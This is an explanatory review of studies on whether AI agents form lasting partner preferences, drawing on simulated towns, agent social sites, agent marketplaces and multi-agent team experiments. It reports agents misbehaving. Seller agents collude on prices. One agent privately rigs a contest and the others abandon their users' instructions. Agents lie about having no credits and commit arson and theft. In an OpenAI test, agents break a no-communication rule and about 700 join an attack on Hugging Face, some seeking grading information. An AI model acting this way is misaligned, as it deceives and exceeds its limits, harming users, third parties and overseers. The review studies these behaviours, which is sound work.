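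The scoring method also affected the networks. Schneider and colleagues scored interactions either with a formula that combined new topics, likes, balance and tone, or with a language model that read the conversation and rated it from 0 to 5. The model's ratings produced denser networks than the formula did, and the statistics of those networks more often matched those of real social networks. Schneider and colleagues ran few repetitions and compared whole networks, so their results don't show whether any particular pair would form again.

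Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a much larger record to look for patterns familiar from human groups in *Experimental evidence on the emergent social network patterns of LLM-driven multi-agent system*. They ran nine simulations of 64 agents for 150 rounds, using DeepSeek-R1. The agents belonged to teams, and each had a score from −100 to 100 for its relationship with every agent it was connected to. The researchers fixed some starting relationships and set others at random. After an interaction, the language model read what had happened and could change a score by up to 3 points. More than 90,000 logged actions led to over 200,000 score updates.

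At the end, agents returned one another's ties more often than in randomly rewired networks that kept each agent's number of incoming and outgoing ties. Two agents that began unconnected but shared a partner were also more likely to form a tie than in the rewired networks, a pattern called triadic closure. Closure was stronger within communities than between them. The average tie between team members was weaker in larger teams.

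Simple arithmetic may explain the team-size result. An agent that acts once per round and deals only with its team has 150 actions to divide among its teammates. That is 50 per teammate in a team of four, but only 10 in a team of 16. With fewer interactions per pair, scores have fewer chances to move away from zero.

Reciprocity is also hard to interpret. There were more than two updates per logged action, so a single event probably often changed both agents' scores for each other. If so, a mutual tie may reflect one judgement by the language model about a conversation rather than one agent's decision to respond to the other. The measures of strength and reciprocity also don't distinguish positive scores from negative ones, so two agents at −60 towards each other count as just as close and reciprocal as two at +60.

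Chen and colleagues report that ties were more likely to be mutual when two agents depended on each other about equally. They measure agent A's dependence on agent B as the share of A's total tie strength that goes to B. But if A has a tie to B and B has none to A, B's dependence on A is zero by definition, so every one-way tie counts as unequal. The measure itself therefore produces part of the relationship between equal dependence and mutual ties.

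Triadic closure is better evidence that the agents' interactions followed a pattern, because the two agents had no tie at the start. It could still arise without either agent choosing the other, for instance if a shared partner brought both into the same activity. Neither closure nor reciprocity requires an agent to have a favourite partner. An agent that exchanged equally with all 63 others would have a perfect reciprocity score.

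## Alliances and feuds in games and simulated societies

The fifty agents in Alisch and colleagues' worlds lost nothing by talking to one partner instead of another. Competition makes the choice matter, because an agent may need another agent's help now and have to beat it later. An alliance, in which two or more agents support each other against or ahead of others, can look like a partner preference but end as soon as one side gains by leaving. In the board game Diplomacy, for example, seven players negotiate in private and can break any promise. A player needs 18 of the 34 supply centres to win outright, so two allies can't both do it.

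### When it pays to keep an ally

Suppose A, B and C play an elimination game for 12 points. Each votes against one of the others, and a player who gets two votes leaves with nothing. If everyone gets one vote, they vote again. The two survivors then each choose whether to share or grab.

| | B shares | B grabs |
|---|---|---|
| A shares | A 6, B 6 | A 3, B 9 |
| A grabs | A 9, B 3 | A 4.5, B 4.5 |

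If they play only once, A does better by grabbing, no matter what B does, and the same is true for B. Both can foresee this and still gain from an alliance, because voting together guarantees each of them 4.5 points. If everyone votes at random, each player survives two times out of three and earns 3 points on average. The alliance lasts for one vote, and A would have gained just as much by allying with C.

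Betrayal can lose a player points overall when the same players may meet again. Suppose A and B have been voting together and sharing. If A grabs, it gains 3 points now (9 instead of 6). If the alliance then breaks down completely, A loses 3 points in every later game (3 instead of 6). Sharing therefore earns A at least as many points if A expects an average of at least one more game, which requires at least a 50% chance of another game after each one. If B instead joins C against A for good, A loses 6 points per later game, and a one-in-three chance is enough. As in Zhu and colleagues' gossip game, a known last game removes the reason to cooperate.

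C can also try to win A's vote with a better offer. Suppose the players can agree on a division before they vote, and A and B plan to take 6 each. C can offer A 7 and keep 5, which leaves both A and C better off. B can then outbid C, and the bidding can go on forever, because whoever is left out gets nothing and can always gain by offering one of the others a little more. An agent that turns down the 7 gives up a point to stay with B. It could be doing so out of caution, since C might accept a better offer from B and leave A with nothing. A should refuse if it thinks the chance of this is above one in seven. An experimenter could rule out caution by ending the bidding as soon as A accepts.

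A separate test is whether A looks for B again in the next game. This test works best when the game assigns new roles at random, as in Ellawela's Avalon tournament, because the old alliance then gives A no new reason to choose B.

### Deals and truces between copies of one model

*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) describes two experiments that gave agents a similar choice between cooperating and defecting. In the first, three to eight sellers with identical costs set prices, each trying to maximise its own profit. Undercutting the others wins customers, so competition should push prices down. Agents with a private channel began to collude almost immediately and had agreed on minimum prices by round 3. Agents without direct communication still matched prices to the penny by reading a public list. In the second, a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, agents that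 could talk to each other all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which lowered everyone's reward.

Anthropic links both results to how similarly copies of one model behave. Two allied copies in the elimination game would probably grab in the same round and get 4.5 points each, so neither would betray the other first. The price agreement included every seller, so it doesn't require favourites either.

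Anthropic also tested whether agents could end a conflict that their instructions had created. Three agents running on the same Claude model had to convert a shared Python program to another language. Each had instructions to use a different language, and none knew about the others at first. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and the conflict escalated. Anthropic ran the test 120 times per model, for four hours each time, and sorted the outcomes into four types: all the agents agreed on a settlement (a truce), one agent shut the others out, all but one gave up, or the conflict never ended.

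Agents running on Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of 120 runs. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or not at all, which Anthropic attributes to those models repeatedly failing to consider others' goals. Most runs with Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 ended within two hours. In some runs, though, agents running on two of the most capable models, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, first won by force, then reversed what they had done and negotiated.

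In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to test whose version performed best and let the winner keep the program. One agent privately looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour its own language. The losers accepted the result, although this meant abandoning their users' instructions. They kept the agreement after it stopped serving their assigned goal, which an agent following only the incentives in the elimination game would not do. But nothing suggests that it mattered which agent they had made the agreement with.

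The rate may also be below 98% in mixed groups, because each agent here faced two copies of itself, and if one was ready to negotiate, the others probably were too. Each run ended with the settlement, so we don't know whether the agents would have favoured each other over a stranger in a later dispute.

More generally, Anthropic observes that agents work well together when they can treat each other like tools, with a defined request and result. They struggle to treat each other as "distinct, long-lived peers" with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. Anthropic adds that agents enter a market with no reputation to lose and "no colleague who remembers them". Their difficulty could therefore be partly due to a lack of records rather than a lack of ability.

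### Emergence World's relationship records

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) gave agents detailed records of one another. The study followed five simulated towns of ten agents each for 15 days. The towns had the same characters, roles, rules and starting conditions, and differed only in the underlying model. Four towns each ran on a single model (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5-mini), and the fifth mixed all four.

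Allies were useful for survival. An agent died if its energy ran out, and recharging cost credits, which agents earned by winning a vote among their peers. They could also give each other credits or steal them. A proposal with 70% of the votes could change the rules or remove an agent from the world.

An agent could label its relationship with another agent as one of 20 types, such as collaborator, rival, best friend or romantic partner. The software stored the label along with a level of trust, a tone, a reason and the number of interactions. It added this information to the agent's prompt on every turn, under headings that ranged from "Close Bonds" to "Tensions".

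Akkil and colleagues designed these records so that relationships could survive gaps in time without agents reconstructing them from memory. Before every action, even one unrelated to B, A would read that B was a close ally, whereas in the earlier data-export example A depended on a search to be reminded of B. A had to change the label to end a tie but could continue it without any further decision, so lasting ties are partly a product of the design.

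The prompt also encouraged strong ties. It described hugging, kissing and flirting as more memorable than words and urged agents to show strong feelings physically. These actions, like punching and intimidating others, helped restore an "influence" score that every agent had to maintain. An experimenter could measure how much the records contributed by swapping the labels for two agents halfway through a run and leaving all other memories in place.

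The table shows how the five worlds ended. Crimes are punches, thefts and arson. The crime totals come from *Emergence World*, a summary by Emergence AI, the company that built the platform. For the mixed world, the table also includes a lower figure from the paper.

| World | Agents alive at the end | Crimes | Share of possible ties ever declared | Labels used, out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 10 | 0 | 36% | 5 |
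| Gemini | 10 | 683 | 48% | 9 |
| Mixed | 3 | 237 or 352 | 38% | 12 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 1% | 1 |
| Grok | 0 | 183 | – | – |

Gemini agents declared the most ties and also committed the most crimes, so a dense network of relationships did not prevent crime. The tie count is a poor guide to how long ties lasted, because it includes every one-way tie an agent ever declared. A tie that an agent dropped after an hour counts as much as one it kept for two weeks.

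Agents proposed many more deals than they are known to have completed. In the Grok world, agents made about 25 explicit offers to buy votes. When Akkil and colleagues checked such offers against the voting and payment records, they could confirm only two completed deals across all five worlds. In the first deal, Flora and Genome each cast the vote they had promised the other. In the second, an agent took a payment for its vote, then publicly rejected the deal and returned the money.

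The audit confirmed 18 cases in the Claude world in which agents asked others for credits while falsely claiming to have none. Many were the same claim sent to several agents, so there were far fewer separate episodes. An ally that gave credits to everyone who asked could easily have been exploited.

### Mira and Flora

The most widely reported relationship was between Mira and Flora. According to ThePrint, the two agents fell in love and labelled each other romantic partners, but their town's failing government disturbed them. Emergence AI reports that Mira later cast the deciding vote for its own removal, which it described in its diary as "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence". Verdict's *Autonomous AI needs safeguards beyond model-level guardrails, study finds* adds that Mira also voted to remove Flora, after both had turned to arson.

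Reports differ on where this happened. Verdict, citing the company, places it in the mixed world. A Romanian news report, *Eșec total al unui experiment de securitate realizat într-un oraș virtual*, places it in the Gemini world. The two worlds are easy to confuse because every world had a Mira and a Flora, and in the mixed world both agents also ran on Gemini.

The story probably took place in the mixed world, which lost seven agents. All ten original agents in the Gemini world were still alive at the end, so nobody can have voted one out. Emergence AI ran each world several times and published one representative run in the paper, so this assumes that the story comes from that run.

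The paper's crime figures fit part of the story. In the mixed world, Flora committed 114 crimes and Mira 102. Together they account for 91% of the paper's total, including 53 arsons. The figures are not entirely consistent, since Akkil and colleagues elsewhere attribute 56 arsons to Flora alone, twice as many as in their table. Their paper doesn't cover the romance or the vote, so the evidence for both is the company's summary and its statements to journalists.

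The relationship is harder to interpret because declaring a romance could have been part of either agent's assigned role. Mira had instructions to run social experiments, set up tests of trust and engineer interactions between agents. Flora was supposed to use its resources to "build loyalty or destabilize rivals".

The vote is also weak evidence of a bond. Removal required 70% of the votes, so most of the other agents must have supported it too. If Mira also voted to remove Flora, it acted against its partner, however the diary described the decision.

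In the mixed world, about one pair of agents would be expected to give each other the same label by chance. Agents there declared about 34 of the 90 possible one-way ties. If they had chosen their targets at random, about six pairs would have declared ties to each other. The paper's measure of diversity implies that two randomly chosen ties had the same label about 19% of the time. A match on "romantic partner" is less likely if that label was rare, but a pair of mutual rivals or best friends could also have seemed notable.

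A single run can show that two agents with this prompt and these records can call each other partners, but not how often that happens or whether Mira would choose Flora again. Emergence AI reports that each world developed in broadly the same way when repeated, but doesn't say whether the same pairs formed. In Alisch and colleagues' repeated worlds, most steady pairs appeared only once.

The Gemini world is a useful comparison because its Mira and Flora had the same roles, prompt and model. If they also became partners there, their roles or some other shared starting condition would be a likely cause. The platform logs every action, so a researcher with the full logs could check this, and see when each agent declared the relationship and whether either later changed the label.

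### Retaliation and feuds

Agents can also single out a particular opponent. In the Grok world, Blackbox punched Anchor on the first day, and Anchor hit back in the same minute. About an hour later, Flora threatened Anchor and stole its credits, and Anchor threatened Flora in return. Similar retaliation continued until the last agent died, within four days.

The roles may again have contributed. Anchor was a "conflict mediator" instructed to create productive conflict, including through physical confrontations, and Blackbox was instructed to take what it could. But agents with the same roles committed no crimes in the Claude world, so the roles alone were not enough to cause the crimes.

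Retaliation alone isn't enough to establish a lasting grudge, because an agent that attacks everyone will also attack those who attacked it. To identify a feud, a researcher would have to show that A attacked B more often than expected from A's general aggressiveness and how often others attacked B.

A clearer case comes from the mixed world, where Kade ran on Claude. On day 10, after Flora had burned down Kade's home and the library twice each, Kade threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. These were Kade's only violations in 4,122 actions. In the Claude world, Kade committed none in 1,826 actions.

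Akkil and colleagues see this as evidence that agents adopt the norms of those around them. Emergence AI goes further in its summary, describing Claude agents in general as turning to intimidation and theft, although Lovely, the other Claude agent in the mixed world, committed no violations. Retaliation explains Kade's behaviour at least as well. Nobody burned Kade's home in the Claude world, so the two worlds differed in provocation as well as population. An experimenter could separate the two explanations by placing Kade among agents that commit many crimes but never against Kade. If Kade still broke the rules, adopting their norms would be the better explanation.

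Even then, Kade's hostility to Flora might not have been personal. Flora burned buildings that everyone used, so any agent might have come to regard it as an enemy. A personal grudge would have to go beyond that shared reputation, for example if agents whose homes had not burned treated Flora better than Kade did.

Kade and Lovely also worked together. On day 12, Lovely published a statistical analysis that cited four earlier papers by agents, one of them Kade's. Akkil and colleagues call this a self-organised research programme between two agents, but one citation in four is limited evidence of a special partnership. The two also co-wrote a letter to a new agent the town hoped to create. By then only three agents remained, so each had two possible co-authors.

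### The September 2026 follow-up

Emergence repeated the experiment with newer models and added unexpected events such as phishing attacks and misinformation. Barkley (2026), in *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*, describes seven worlds that ran for 16 days. La Nación's *En un experimento, agentes de IA inventaron su propio idioma* lists eight, seven with a single model each and one with a mix, so Barkley probably counted only the single-model worlds. The Grok world, now running on Grok 4.3, died out on the fourth day, much as the earlier one had.

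In one scenario, agents accepted false information from others without checking it and voted to "kill" another agent. A majority can form this way without a lasting alliance, because the voters only have to believe the same rumour. To test for an alliance, researchers would have to check whether the same agents also voted together on unrelated proposals more often than their general tendency to vote yes would predict.

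The agents also developed their own expressions. One, "ledger remembers who", was a warning that no action would go unpunished, and agents used it almost 5,000 times. The researchers could not understand up to about 55% of messages in the Gemini world, while the figure was nearly always below 5% in the Qwen and Mistral worlds. Baronchelli (2026), in *Sharp transition towards shared vocabularies in multi-agent systems*, points out that the agents were neither told to invent expressions nor rewarded for it.

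Like the private conventions in the lever game, a shared vocabulary can give agents a practical reason to stay with familiar partners. But these expressions spread through whole populations, so they would give agents a reason to prefer any resident over an outsider, not one resident over another. Researchers could test whether the vocabulary explains a preference for residents by adding a newcomer that had learned it from the logs. If residents still preferred to work with each other, the vocabulary would not fully explain their preference.

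## What has been seen on agent platforms, in markets and in working teams

Emergence AI wrote the roles in its simulated towns and logged every action. Agents also meet on public social sites, in markets and in working teams. Some of these deployments involve many more agents at once than any simulated town, but researchers can rarely rerun them, and the published data often leave out what an agent saw before it chose a partner.

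### Repeat contact on Moltbook

Moltbook is a discussion site for AI agents that opened in late January 2026. Agents post in topical communities, comment and vote, much as people do on Reddit. According to *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026), they register with a software key and can optionally link their account to a human operator. Many also do other work, for instance as personal assistants or coding agents.

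Researchers began collecting data within days. *Humans welcome to observe* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sorted 44,411 early posts by topic and toxicity. To find out whether agents return to the same partners, researchers also need to know who commented on whose posts. *Emergence of Fragility in LLM-based Social Networks* (Sodano, Sciangula and colleagues, 2026) collected 1.54 million comments from 39,924 accounts and linked each commenter to the post's author.

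| Per account | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| Different accounts that commented on its posts | 14.4 | 6 |
| Comments it received | 37.4 | 8 |
| Comments it wrote | 38.6 | 1 |

Dividing 37.4 comments by 14.4 commenters gives about 2.6 comments from each, so repeat contact did occur. But a few busy accounts raise this average. The busiest wrote 120,969 comments, about 8% of the total and one for every two posts in the data. Even if it had divided them equally among all the other accounts, each would have received three.

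The links also miss some conversations. If A and B argue for an hour under a post by C, the network links each of them to C but not to each other. The data are also incomplete. A screenshot of Moltbook's homepage from around the same time showed more than 12 million comments, roughly eight times as many as Sodano and colleagues collected, so a pair that met under five different posts may appear in the data only once.

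Few agents on Moltbook commented back. *Form Without Function* (2026) found 1,151,825 links from one agent to another, of which 3.3% were reciprocated, making 18,855 mutual pairs. It concludes that replies on the site are driven by the feed rather than by relationships. In Alisch and colleagues' simulated worlds, by contrast, 82% of private-message links were reciprocated. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026), which covers the site's first three and a half days, looked for repeated mutual exchange and for conversations that lasted beyond a single reply. It describes contact on the site as fast but shallow, with much templated and duplicate text.

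A return rate of 3.3% is well above what random commenting would produce. In Sodano and colleagues' network, the average account received comments from 14 of about 40,000 others, so a random link would be returned about 0.04% of the time. Differences in how active accounts are could explain much of the gap. The same network has a dense core of 343 accounts, each with at least 102 links to others in the core. If those links were random, about 15% would be returned. A fair comparison would therefore keep each account's number of links fixed, as it would for the recurring pairs in Alisch and colleagues' worlds.

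### What feeds, operators and extra accounts can produce

A feed can bring the same two agents together repeatedly. Suppose agent A wakes once an hour and comments on one of the ten top-ranked posts at random. If B always has one post in the top ten, A will comment on B's posts about 17 times a week, whether or not it has noticed who B is. Attention on Moltbook is concentrated enough for this to matter. *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook* (2026) found that the most popular tenth of agents received nearly half of all incoming interactions.

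The same study found an unusually high rate of closed triangles, in which an agent's contacts are also in contact with each other. Among people, this often indicates a circle of friends, but on a site with one popular feed it could also mean that the busiest agents all comment on the same posts, including one another's.

Human operators can also create ties. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* (2026) ranks accounts by how often they lie on the shortest chain of contacts between two other accounts. FinallyOffline, a culture magazine, ranks first, and Editor-in-Chief, which describes itself as that magazine's editorial voice, ranks third. Contact between them would reflect how the magazine is organised more than either agent's preferences. The top twelve also include a tool for using Moltbook and a bot for tipping other agents. Agents may contact these two repeatedly because they need the service.

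An operator who runs several accounts can make them appear loyal to one another. If an operator instructs 20 accounts to comment on one another's posts, they form 190 mutual pairs. About a hundred such operators would produce as many mutual pairs as *Form Without Function* found in its whole dataset. There is no evidence that this happened, but researchers can't reliably group accounts by owner because linking an account to a human is optional. Some accounts may not be agents, since Huamani (2026) reported in *Moltbook, the Reddit for bots, alarms the tech world* that some people appeared to be posing as AI on the site.

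### Following on Chirper.ai

Chirper.ai is an older site that resembles X. A person writes a short description of an agent's identity, interests and personality, and the platform runs the agent. *Gender Dynamics and Homophily in a Social Network of LLM Agents* (2026) uses Chirper.ai data from May 2023 to April 2024, covering about 70,000 agents and more than 140 million posts. The agents averaged about 2,000 posts each over the year, so the same agents had plenty of time to meet repeatedly.

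The studies mostly analyse who follows whom, and a few accounts have a very large share of those ties. *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics* (2026) divided the follow network into communities and tested for homophily by comparing each agent's posts with those of its own community and those of 100 random agents outside it. Agents' posts were more similar to those of their own community. The study also considers whether agents became alike only after following each other, since they read and respond to the accounts they follow.

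Neither explanation requires a preference for an individual. Following also takes only one decision. After A follows B, the platform keeps showing A B's posts, and A may keep replying for months without choosing B again. This happened in Alisch and colleagues' memory exchange, where Leonard's account went on answering Mary because it still followed her. Chirper.ai could test this by silently removing B's posts from A's feed for a week and recording whether A looks for B. Because the platform runs the agents, it could also check what A remembered about B at the time.

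### Did the agents in Project Deal return to earlier partners?

Trading leaves a clearer record than commenting because both sides have to agree. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), run in December 2025, Claude agents traded real belongings on behalf of 69 employees. Each agent had a $100 budget and instructions based on an interview with the employee it represented. For a week, software gave the agents turns in random order in a Slack channel, where they could list items, make offers and close deals without asking anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

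The rules let an agent buy from the same seller as often as it liked. Anthropic's report covers prices, fairness and the advantage of stronger models, but not how often the same two agents traded again. Any such count would need to be compared with chance. If each of the 186 deals had joined a random pair from the 2,346 possible among 69 agents, about seven pairs would have traded more than once. Sellers with many desirable items would push that number up. Agents averaged fewer than three purchases each, too few to show that any one buyer had a favourite seller, although an excess of repeat pairs across the whole market might be detectable.

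Anthropic ran the market four times with the same people and goods, a rare chance to see whether the same pairs form again. At least one pair did, in two runs where the same buyer bought the same broken folding bike from the same seller, for $38 when the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 was selling and $65 when Claude Opus 4.5 was. The buyer's owner wanted a bike, so the goods explain the match. Across the four runs, 161 items sold at least twice, and many other pairs may have recurred for the same reason.

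Ties between the owners could also have influenced the agents. One participant told Claude that the other traders were coworkers and that it was important to come across as nice. To separate an agent's preference from its owner's tastes and friendships, Anthropic could offer a buying agent two identical items at the same price, one from a seller it had dealt with before and one from a new seller. Both sellers would have names that didn't identify the employees they represented.

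In another exchange, a seller's agent expressed delight that its ping-pong balls were going to "a fellow Claude". Every agent in the market was a Claude model, so the remark would have applied equally to any partner.

### First offers in Magentic Marketplace

Microsoft's simulated market, *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), had no repeat customers. Some agents bought on behalf of customers, and others sold on behalf of restaurants or building contractors. A customer's agent searched a directory, wrote to businesses, received offers and paid. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer had a single request, such as a particular dish at a restaurant with outdoor seating, so no agent had a reason to come back. Anyone can use the software and add features such as reviews and ratings.

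The experiments did show a habit that would look like loyalty in a market with repeat orders. All the models strongly favoured the first offer they received, which gave fast replies an advantage of 10 to 30 times over better quality. Suppose three restaurants suit a customer equally well, and the agent is ten times as likely to accept the first offer as either of the others. The first restaurant then gets 10 out of every 12 orders. If B always replies first, A would send B about 17 of its next 20 orders even if it had no memory at all. Waiting until all the offers arrive and then showing them to A in random order would remove B's advantage.

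Most models also contacted only a small fraction of the businesses they found. If the directory returned the same names in the same order each time, an agent like this would keep dealing with the same few suppliers and never learn about the rest.

A short list of familiar suppliers might serve customers well. Bansal and colleagues measured the customer's benefit as the value of a fully met request minus the price. When they increased the number of search results from three to 100, the total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 (using minimal reasoning) and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. An agent would avoid this loss by returning to a business that had already met its needs. Like the work of briefing a new partner, discussed earlier, this would be an instrumental reason to stay. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may search better.

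With the benefit formula, an experimenter could also measure a preference in dollars. Suppose B and C both meet A's request every week, but B charges $11 and C charges $10. If A has seen both prices and still buys from B, it gives up $1 of its customer's benefit each time. The experimenter could then raise B's price until A stops buying from B.

### Public scores as records of partners

Moltbook has a reputation system in which an agent's karma score rises and falls with other agents' votes. Like any pooled record, the score can't show whether one particular agent favours another. *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* cites an estimate that the top tenth of posts receives 96.6% of all upvotes, so newcomers that use scores to choose whom to read will meet much the same agents.

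Registries that record each rating separately are more useful for studying whether clients return to the same agents. ERC-8004, the proposed Ethereum standard, attaches clients' feedback to an agent's identity. If a client rates the same agent ten times, it has presumably hired that agent repeatedly. But only clients that leave feedback would appear, and an agent could fake repeat customers by opening several accounts and rating itself. A registry would also have to show which other agents the client could have hired before researchers could tell whether it preferred the one it chose.

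### How coordinating agents get their helpers

In many working teams, the coordinator creates helpers only when it needs them. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a lead agent that plans a search and creates several agents to carry out parts of it at the same time. A helper created for one question has no history with the lead agent. The lead agent could come to prefer a kind of helper, for instance by reusing the same instructions, but it has no particular helper to return to.

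Coordinators that choose among existing agents or tools have more opportunity to develop favourites. As noted earlier, GPT-5.5 tended to delegate to OpenAI models in DecisionBench, and list order strongly affected which tools were chosen, but neither bias shows a preference for an individual. Offering the coordinator a choice between a familiar helper and a fresh copy of it would test for one.

Anthropic had teams of 10 to 80 agents build a text-based game over 12 hours, using a shared forum and code repository. For each file an agent worked on, the researchers measured how much of the code came from other agents. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview mostly kept to their own files, which avoided conflicts but left them with little need for partners. Agents running Sonnet 5 shared files more and still got most of their changes accepted. Giving the agents fixed roles, or putting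 one in charge as CEO, made little difference.

This measure groups all other authors together. If others wrote 40% of a file, they could be one close collaborator or twenty passing contributors. The code store should show which, because such systems normally record who wrote each change. Researchers could count how often one agent built on another's work compared with the work of others active on the same part of the game. Without that comparison, two agents would appear to prefer each other just because both worked on combat.

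Specialisation could also create steady partners. In another of Anthropic's experiments, 45 agents looked for security flaws in open-source software and discussed their findings in a forum. They built their own tools and learned to specialise in particular kinds of flaw. An agent with a question about one kind would have good reason to return to the same specialist, but another agent with equal skill should be just as useful to it.

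### Learning which colleague to distrust

An agent must remember which colleagues were reliable to choose well among them. Anthropic tested something close to this by having an agent make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the agent that any of them might be unreliable. Because the reports overlapped, false ones eventually contradicted honest ones. At higher rates of lying, the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62%, while that of Mythos 5 stayed at about 85%.

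Mythos 5 may have worked out which scout was lying and stopped believing it. It could also have done well without remembering any scout, by siding with the majority on each decision, such as when two scouts report that a road is blocked and a third reports that it is clear. An experimenter could test this by swapping the names of the liar and an honest scout halfway through. An agent that had learned to distrust the liar by name would then wrongly reject honest reports for a while, whereas one that followed the majority would carry on as before.

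### Giving something up for the group

A test at OpenAI in July 2026 produced an unusually detailed record of agents helping one another at their own expense. The agents had separate cybersecurity tasks and weren't supposed to communicate, but about 1,200 of them did, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the messages and about 1,300 transcripts for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems.

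Agents often shared discoveries that brought no clear benefit to their own tasks. Some ran experiments that could make them fail, or ended their own run early, to get information for the others. They referred to the "collective" and their "peers" in their reasoning. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes Andrew Hall, a researcher at Anthropic, who found this focus on collective over individual goals one of the most striking parts of the report.

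The agents that volunteered often had little to lose. Those looking for volunteers approached agents that had nearly used up their computing budget, and several volunteers believed their own task was already lost. One agent with a large remaining budget hesitated, but agreed after others urged it on, reasoning that its own chances might already be close to zero. At least some agents limited what they would risk for the group. One abandoned a risky experiment because the likely benefit to the group didn't justify the risk to its own task.

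Many also shared interests with the group. An AI model sorted the stated motives of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour. It classified 97 as wanting information about how their tasks would be scored and 21 as mentioning helping peers, strengthening the collective or reciprocity. Wijk and colleagues didn't check these labels in detail. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the incident, to read the transcripts, and they warn that such analysis was often unreliable.

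i24NEWS's *AI agents are learning to work together* (2026) reports three possible explanations from Or Rubin, a sociologist at Tel Aviv University. The agents may have given in to pressure because training made them agreeable, copied the solidarity and self-sacrifice in human writing, or learned from training that rewarded groups for shared success. Rubin stresses that these are hypotheses. None of them requires an agent to care which particular colleague benefits. An agreeable agent would give way to anyone who asked persistently, and training on shared success would favour the whole team.

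Agents also often posted their results for everyone, including agents that had not yet arrived. This helps the group and may show loyalty to it, but it is not a preference for a particular partner.

Agents addressed almost 25,000 messages to named recipients, and a name usually referred to the same agent throughout. A few agents set up personal inboxes, and two left messages in each other's, but those two were probably working on the same task and so had an obvious reason to stay in touch. One coordinator sent about a tenth of all work assignments while it was active, so many agents dealt with it repeatedly without having chosen it. Agents very rarely made explicit offers of help in return for help.

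The messages could still contain partner preferences not isolated in the published report. Suppose A answers 20 of 40 requests from agents that have helped it, but only 10 of 40 from agents it hasn't dealt with. If the two sets match in task, urgency and timing, A is favouring its earlier helpers. A stricter comparison would include requests from agents that had been just as helpful, but only to others, to separate gratitude from respect for a good reputation. Even then, the study covers less than a week, so the result would show persistence within one long run, not between sessions.

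### The log that a partner-level analysis needs

In all of these deployments, researchers would need to know what else the agent could have done each time, as well as who dealt with whom, to tell a preference from a pattern that only looks like one.

| What to record at each choice | Explanation it helps to test |
|---|---|
| Every candidate the agent saw, in order, with scores | List position and general popularity |
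| Who was online, and when each reply or offer arrived | Availability and speed |
| Each candidate's permanent identity, model and operator | Duplicate accounts and favouritism towards a group |
| The notes and earlier messages in the agent's prompt | Whether the agent could recognise the partner at all |
| Requests it ignored or refused | General sociability |
| The result of each exchange | Expected payoff |

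Anthropic's Slack channels should already contain most of this for Project Deal, since the agents made their offers there. In Magentic Marketplace, every message passes through a central server, so researchers would mainly have to give customers more than one request. Moltbook is the hardest case because its public pages show comments but not what an agent read before commenting, and an agent's notes may be on its owner's computer.

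Small teams that stay together for a long time could provide better evidence than a large site, because each agent would choose among the same few colleagues hundreds of times. Researchers could start with AI Village, a public experiment in which a small group of agents works together over a long period. They could count direct requests for help and check whether an agent's favourite colleague stays the same after a new task begins. They would also have to repeat some of the choices with the colleagues' names swapped, which they can't do from the public record alone.
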